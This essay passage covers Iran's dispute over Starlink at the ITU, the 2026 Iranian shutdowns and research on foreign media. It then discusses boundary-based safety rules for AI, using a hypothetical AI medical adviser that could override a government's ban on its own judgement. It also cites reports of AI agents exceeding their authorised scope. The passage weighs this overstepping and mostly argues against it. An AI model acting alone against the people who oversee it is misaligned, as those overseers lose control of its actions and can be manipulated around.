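Iran first had to show that Starlink worked there. Its tests with a terminal inside the country satisfied the Board by the third meeting on the case. Norway and the United States replied that Starlink did not sell or activate terminals in Iran and had disabled those Iran had identified. They said it was not practicable to check where every terminal was. *US FCC to regulators LEO constellations can't deny coverage by geography* (Space Intel Report, 2024) reports that the US regulator even claimed operators of networks like Starlink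 could not switch off service to one country, and points to operators that had done so.

Two facts count heavily against the American and Norwegian reply. Users in Iran saw a warning message in English and Persian, so the system could evidently detect their location. Starlink had also disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area. The Board concluded that once a government reports unauthorised transmissions, the operator must do what is practicable to stop them, even if the government cannot locate the terminals. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by the digital rights group ASL19, says the Board agreed with Norway that each terminal has to be identified, but the Board's record contradicts this.

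In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying with the rules, but concluded that the Board itself had no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate. By the summer meeting neither country had replied, and the Board repeated its requests. It will report the problem to the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027. Tech Policy Press's *Global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up* says that Iran, later joined by Russia, had already got unauthorised satellite services onto the conference agenda.

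Iran's foreign ministry kept up the pressure in the meantime, summoning Norway's ambassador on 4 October and saying that Starlink compromised Iran's security and sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

Iran has the better case under the radio rules but a very poor one under Article 19, which the Board's decisions do not discuss. The law on wartime relief forbids governments from arbitrarily refusing food, while the Radio Regulations place no similar limit on refusing a licence. If Starlink fully obeyed the Regulations, it would help Iran enforce a shutdown that probably violates its people's rights.

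### The shutdowns of 2026

Iran cut off access to the global internet for three weeks during protests in January 2026, and again for 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February (Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’*, 2026, republished from Al Jazeera). Connectivity fell to about 1% of its pre-war level, although many government employees and state media stayed online (The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout*). These exemptions suggest the shutdown was meant more to control opinion than to protect against cyberattacks.

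Ahmad Ahmadian, whose organisation helps Iranians get online, estimated that there were 50,000 Starlink terminals in the country in January, with about half in use, or one for roughly 3,700 people (NPR's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* (2026)). Owners share their connections with neighbours, but even if ten people used each working terminal, less than 0.3% of the population would have access. A terminal that normally costs about $600 sold for well over $1,000 on the black market, according to The Straits Times' *How Musk’s Starlink is helping Iranians pierce an internet blackout*. SpaceX appears to have waived the monthly fee.

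Activists said that many of the protest videos that reached the outside world in January went out through Starlink, so the terminals may have mattered more for sending evidence out than for bringing news in. The researcher Farzaneh Badiei told NPR that the authorities kill many more people whenever they shut down the internet. Even if that is true, the pattern does not show how many lives a connection saves, because a government planning a massacre has a reason to order a shutdown first.

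Iran counters Starlink with jammers, false GPS signals, patrols and drones that look for dishes on rooftops. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) reports an official's claim that Iran's January operation against the terminals was completely successful. Alp Toker, founder of the internet monitoring group NetBlocks, told Reuters at the time that service was patchy, while one user in western Iran said people in border towns and cities were largely unaffected.

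Using or owning a terminal carries a sentence of six months to two years, and importing or distributing one carries up to five years. In wartime, a person who sends out videos that officials see as a threat to national security can face 25 years in prison, and espionage charges can bring the death penalty.

The same official called Starlink a "tool of war" that Iran's enemies use for command and spying. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made that charge easier to believe when he held up a terminal at the UN on 24 September and praised it for giving Iranians information. His gesture may make it harder for an Iranian who uses Starlink to call her family to persuade a court that she is not a spy. Users also depend on Musk, who cut Starlink's service during a Ukrainian advance in 2022, as Reuters reported.

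### Whether foreign media change minds

The best experiment on uncensored internet access took place in China. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months. They gave roughly a thousand of them, chosen at random, free software to bypass the government's internet filter. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

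Some of the students with the software also received newsletters and took quizzes for four months, with small cash prizes for answers they could find in foreign news. They started reading foreign news sites and continued after the prizes stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Access alone had changed little because most students did not expect foreign news to be worth their time until they had tried it.

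The random assignment makes this strong evidence about students in Beijing, who had plenty of domestic entertainment and little fear of punishment. It applies less well to Iranians in a shutdown, who had lost contact with their families as well as access to foreign newspapers.

Foreign media can even help a dictatorship. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller studied young East Germans in the late 1980s. Most of the country could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach much of the area around Dresden. They used this gap in reception to separate the effect of television from the tastes of people who chose to watch it. They found that watching it made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government, probably because it offered an escape from dull evenings. The method assumes that the Dresden area was otherwise like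 the rest of the country, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

Evidence from North Korea comes mostly from people who left. In *A Quiet Opening* (2012), Nat Kretchun and Jane Kim reported that nearly half of the refugees and travellers they studied had watched a foreign DVD in the country. In a much larger survey that South Korea's unification ministry published in 2024, more than 80% of those who had left between 2016 and 2020 had seen foreign videos.

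Those figures almost certainly overstate how many people in North Korea watch foreign films. About four-fifths of the people in the ministry's survey came from areas near China, where smuggled goods are easiest to find, and viewers may be more likely than others to leave. If only 20% of North Koreans watched foreign films but viewers were four times as likely as others to escape, half of the people who escaped would be viewers. The surveys also cannot show whether the films made people want to leave or whether people who already wanted to leave looked for the films. And because North Korea closed its border in 2020 and few people have escaped since, the surveys contain little evidence of how the 2020 law has changed what people dare to watch.

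## Consent rules for AI systems

Ministers, agency heads, lawyers and pilots made the decisions in all of these cases. AI systems that can send messages and run software on their own may soon face similar decisions. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that such a system should not cross the boundaries of people or groups without their consent. They were mostly thinking about preventing catastrophes, and peaceful help that a government forbids is a difficult case for their rule.

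### Critch's definition of a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) defines a boundary mathematically. He divides the world at each moment into a living system's inside (V), its environment (E) and the boundary between them. The boundary has an active part (A), through which the system acts on the world, and a passive part (P), through which the world affects the system. For a person, A could roughly be speech and movement, and P the senses.

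The boundary is intact if outside influences reach the inside only through the passive part. Critch calls any other inward influence infiltration. With a prime for the next moment, it is

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much a look at the environment would improve a prediction of the system's next state and actions, for someone who already knows V, A and P. Critch then combines the values over time, for example by averaging them. A spoken sentence arrives through the ears and adds nothing to infiltration, while an electrode that changes somebody's thoughts directly adds a lot.

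Critch comes close to defining consent when he describes boundary crossings that are not violations. Each system has a decision rule that takes V, A and P and gives the probabilities of what the system does next. Suppose two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. By this standard, a "yes" that someone produced by tampering with Bailey's inside would not count as consent.

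Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) lists Critch's examples of boundaries, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border. Critch offers, as speculation, the idea that living systems tend to develop shared protocols for respecting boundaries because outsiders can detect a boundary from flows of information without knowing anyone's preferences.

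### Boundaries in a safety specification

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wanted to use boundaries to specify what an AI system's plans must never do. Under his proposal, people would keep a very capable system isolated and accept only plans that are for limited tasks and provably meet safety criteria. One criterion is that a plan must not violate "the natural boundaries of humans", as *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes him. He first set out the approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) and later developed it into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA.

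The proposal depends on what Dalrymple calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that humanity would very likely survive if a certain set of features of the world, all of which humans can understand, were kept near zero. Boundary violations are his main candidate for those features. *Safety First* explains that this approach is appealing because safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, which may be easier to achieve than giving a system all of humanity's values.

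The rule therefore forbids harm but does not generally require rescue. According to an explanation in Lakin's compilation, the plan probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows inside the patient's boundary, but it could protect them from violence and pandemics. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* describes a broader version, a "night-watchman" system, which scores a situation by how the worst-off citizen fares, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. That system would have a reason to act if a government cut off a town's water, but not necessarily if it cut off medical advice.

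In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written exchange, Dalrymple agreed that he mainly meant boundaries around humans, and perhaps also around nations and institutions. He wanted to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or excluding them from cooperation. His example of consent was a patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that protected the patient's skin without understanding consent would prevent the operation. Dalrymple hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would solve this, but did not yet know how to fill in the mathematics.

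### A message that crosses two boundaries

Suppose a charity runs an AI medical adviser from a neighbouring country. Cholera breaks out in a region whose government has banned outside medical advice, and no one else is treating the children there. Their parents have asked for help. The system can reach their phones by satellite and tell them how to make a home oral rehydration solution from a litre of clean water, six level teaspoons of sugar and half a level teaspoon of salt.

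Neither Critch nor Dalrymple compares boundaries with the law on relief, so this comparison extends their definitions. A mother reads the satellite message and decides whether to follow it. The message reaches her through her passive boundary and leaves her decision rule running, so it does not violate her boundary. If the state is also a living system, its passive boundary presumably includes its border posts and licensed networks. The message bypasses them, which counts as infiltration.

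Critch's formula can measure both effects, but it does not rank the mother's boundary against the one around her country. Dalrymple's emphasis on humans favours the mother. A commenter on the 2024 exchange pointed out that some boundaries, such as the sovereignty of communities, depend on local law and custom, and made the practical suggestion of building systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. Designers who took national borders from the law would have reason to adopt its limits on when a government may refuse relief. In a country like Sudan, they would also have to decide which of two governments represents the state.

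A system that defends boundaries could have a reason to help a child with cholera, because the bacteria enter the body from outside, but it would have no such reason to help a child with leukaemia. Relief law does not make this distinction, and it is hard to see why a rule for AI should.

Later work has not settled whose refusal counts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks, but does not answer, whose consent should govern an AI agent's effects on bystanders who never dealt with it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent's limits include all the hard boundaries that bind it, whichever party set them. A "consent gate" and an "action firewall" would enforce these limits, and the system could not change either one by learning. This would make it harder to persuade the system to cross a limit with a clever argument, but somebody must still decide whether the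 boundaries set by the government in the example bind the agent.

### Four rules for the medical adviser

Designers could give the system any of four rules. The table shows how each rule applies to three versions of the story. In the first, the government wants to punish the region for supporting rebels, so it bans the system's advice. In the second, the local strain of cholera resists an antibiotic the system recommends, so the government bans the advice until the charity corrects it. In the third, a foreign spy agency posing as a partner of the charity has asked the system to collect patients' locations, so the government bans the system's messages.

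| Rule | Ban as punishment | Ban on faulty advice | Ban on a spying operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal binds | Does not send | Does not send | Does not send |
| An arbitrary refusal is void, and the system decides | Sends | Does not send, if it believes the government | Sends, if the spies fool it |
| A refusal is void only if an independent body says so | Sends after a ruling | Does not send | Does not send, if the body checks the sender |
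| The patient's consent is enough | Sends | Sends | Sends |

If an AI system must obey every refusal by a host government, it is predictable, and no one can persuade it to help with an operation that the government has forbidden. But any official who controls a territory can then let people die by refusing aid, and the rule treats a government that is starving a town the same as one that wants an antibiotic checked.

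If the patient's consent is enough, it is acceptable to send a mother information that could save her child even if a hostile government objects. Critch cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, as a strong example of respect for a person's own decisions. But the mother may not know that the antibiotic will not work or that somebody is recording where she lives. The messages may also endanger people who never agreed to receive them, such as a North Korean farmer who finds a memory stick in his field. The mother's consent is a good reason to send her a rehydration recipe, but a weak reason to send anything that could hurt her neighbours.

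An independent body could hear the government's reasons and examine the sender, but it could be slow. The Security Council took nearly five months to go from demanding access to Syria to overriding the government's refusal, and cholera can kill many children in that time. A body can also be captured, as Russia's vetoes showed. No body currently has the power to overrule a ban on medical advice. If one did, it could save time by approving simple messages before an outbreak. A rehydration recipe is the same in every country, so doctors could check it years in advance.

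### Should the system judge the refusal?

Letting the system ignore arbitrary refusals is most appealing when the people who grant permission are causing the harm. A body that needs five months or a unanimous vote of great powers may never recognize that a ban is a punishment. The system might also know more than a distant official, since it could be reading thousands of messages from parents about sick children. Wrongly ignoring a ban may also do less harm than wrongly obeying one. An unnecessary rehydration recipe does little harm, while obeying an unlawful ban during a cholera outbreak could lead to many deaths.

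However, a system that acts on its own verdict is judging a case in which it is also a party. The share of its overrides that are wrong depends on how many bans are arbitrary as well as on its accuracy. Suppose it meets 1,000 bans, of which 50 are arbitrary. It recognises 90% of those and wrongly calls 10% of the valid bans arbitrary. It will then override 45 arbitrary bans and 95 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its overrides will be wrong. If half of the bans were arbitrary, only a tenth of its overrides would be wrong. These numbers are invented. Nobody has the real ones, which designers would need before they could trust the rule.

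A nurse who confuses the amounts of salt and sugar can harm the families she visits, but if the system makes the same mistake, it could send a dangerously salty recipe to 200,000 phones in a minute. A second copy of the same model may not catch the error, because it is probably prone to the same mistakes.

People would also learn to exploit the rule, since they could get past a government's refusal just by convincing the system that it was arbitrary. A system that sees only messages would have little chance of detecting a ruse like the vaccination campaign in Pakistan. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries* recalls the science-fiction robot that decides to protect humanity by overriding it, but says today's agents are far from that.

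Relief law offers some support for caution, since even when a government refuses aid arbitrarily, other states and the UN gain no general right to enter. The comparison is imperfect, because sending a text message is different from sending a convoy, and the mother has a right to receive information. The charity is not bound by the rules on sovereignty, so its staff could decide to defy the ban and accept the legal risk. The system could give them its evidence that the ban is a punishment and let them decide. This would keep much of the benefit of the system's judgement while leaving people responsible for the decision. This approach would fail if nobody at the charity could be reached in time, or if its managers were afraid of the government. In those cases, a firm rule against the system acting alone could lead to deaths that good judgement would have prevented.

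### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Many reports in 2026 described AI systems exceeding their authorised scope, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 261 of the 695 incidents it studied this way. In their published rules, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both tell their models not to do this, but they explain the rule differently.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it makes an exception for human oversight. Anthropic's model, Claude, should give more weight to not undermining appropriate oversight than to its broader ethical views, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Claude should also resist attempts to convince it that harmful behaviour is justified. The January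 2026 version asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation.

Anthropic also says firm rules make the most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to a system that decides for itself which government bans are void. Anthropic admits that rigid rules can lead to poor outcomes in situations nobody foresaw, and the death of a child while the system waits for permission would be one such outcome.

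OpenAI relies more on lines of authority. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey developers and users, except in certain categories that require refusal or a safer answer, and to limit side effects and stay within bounds. The model must not enforce laws or morality on its own initiative, for instance by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The medical adviser could therefore choose the wording of a message the charity had approved, but could not decide on its own to send it to a forbidden region.

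Both companies let a model refuse a task, which is different from acting without permission. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline openly as a "transparent conscientious objector". The medical adviser could refuse if the government asked it to identify parents who had received the recipe. It could also object if the charity told it not to send the recipe, but it should not send the recipe secretly.

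The case is harder when a charity orders the system to send the recipe despite the government's ban. Both documents mainly protect the authority of the people who build, run and use the model. OpenAI's chain of command consists of the company, developers and users, so a foreign health ministry has no place in it. Nor is the ministry obviously one of the overseers Anthropic has in mind. The model would instead have to consider the ban when assessing whether sending the message is legal and whether it would endanger the parents. Neither company's rules on authority cover whether a government that controls a territory can refuse help on behalf of the people who live there.
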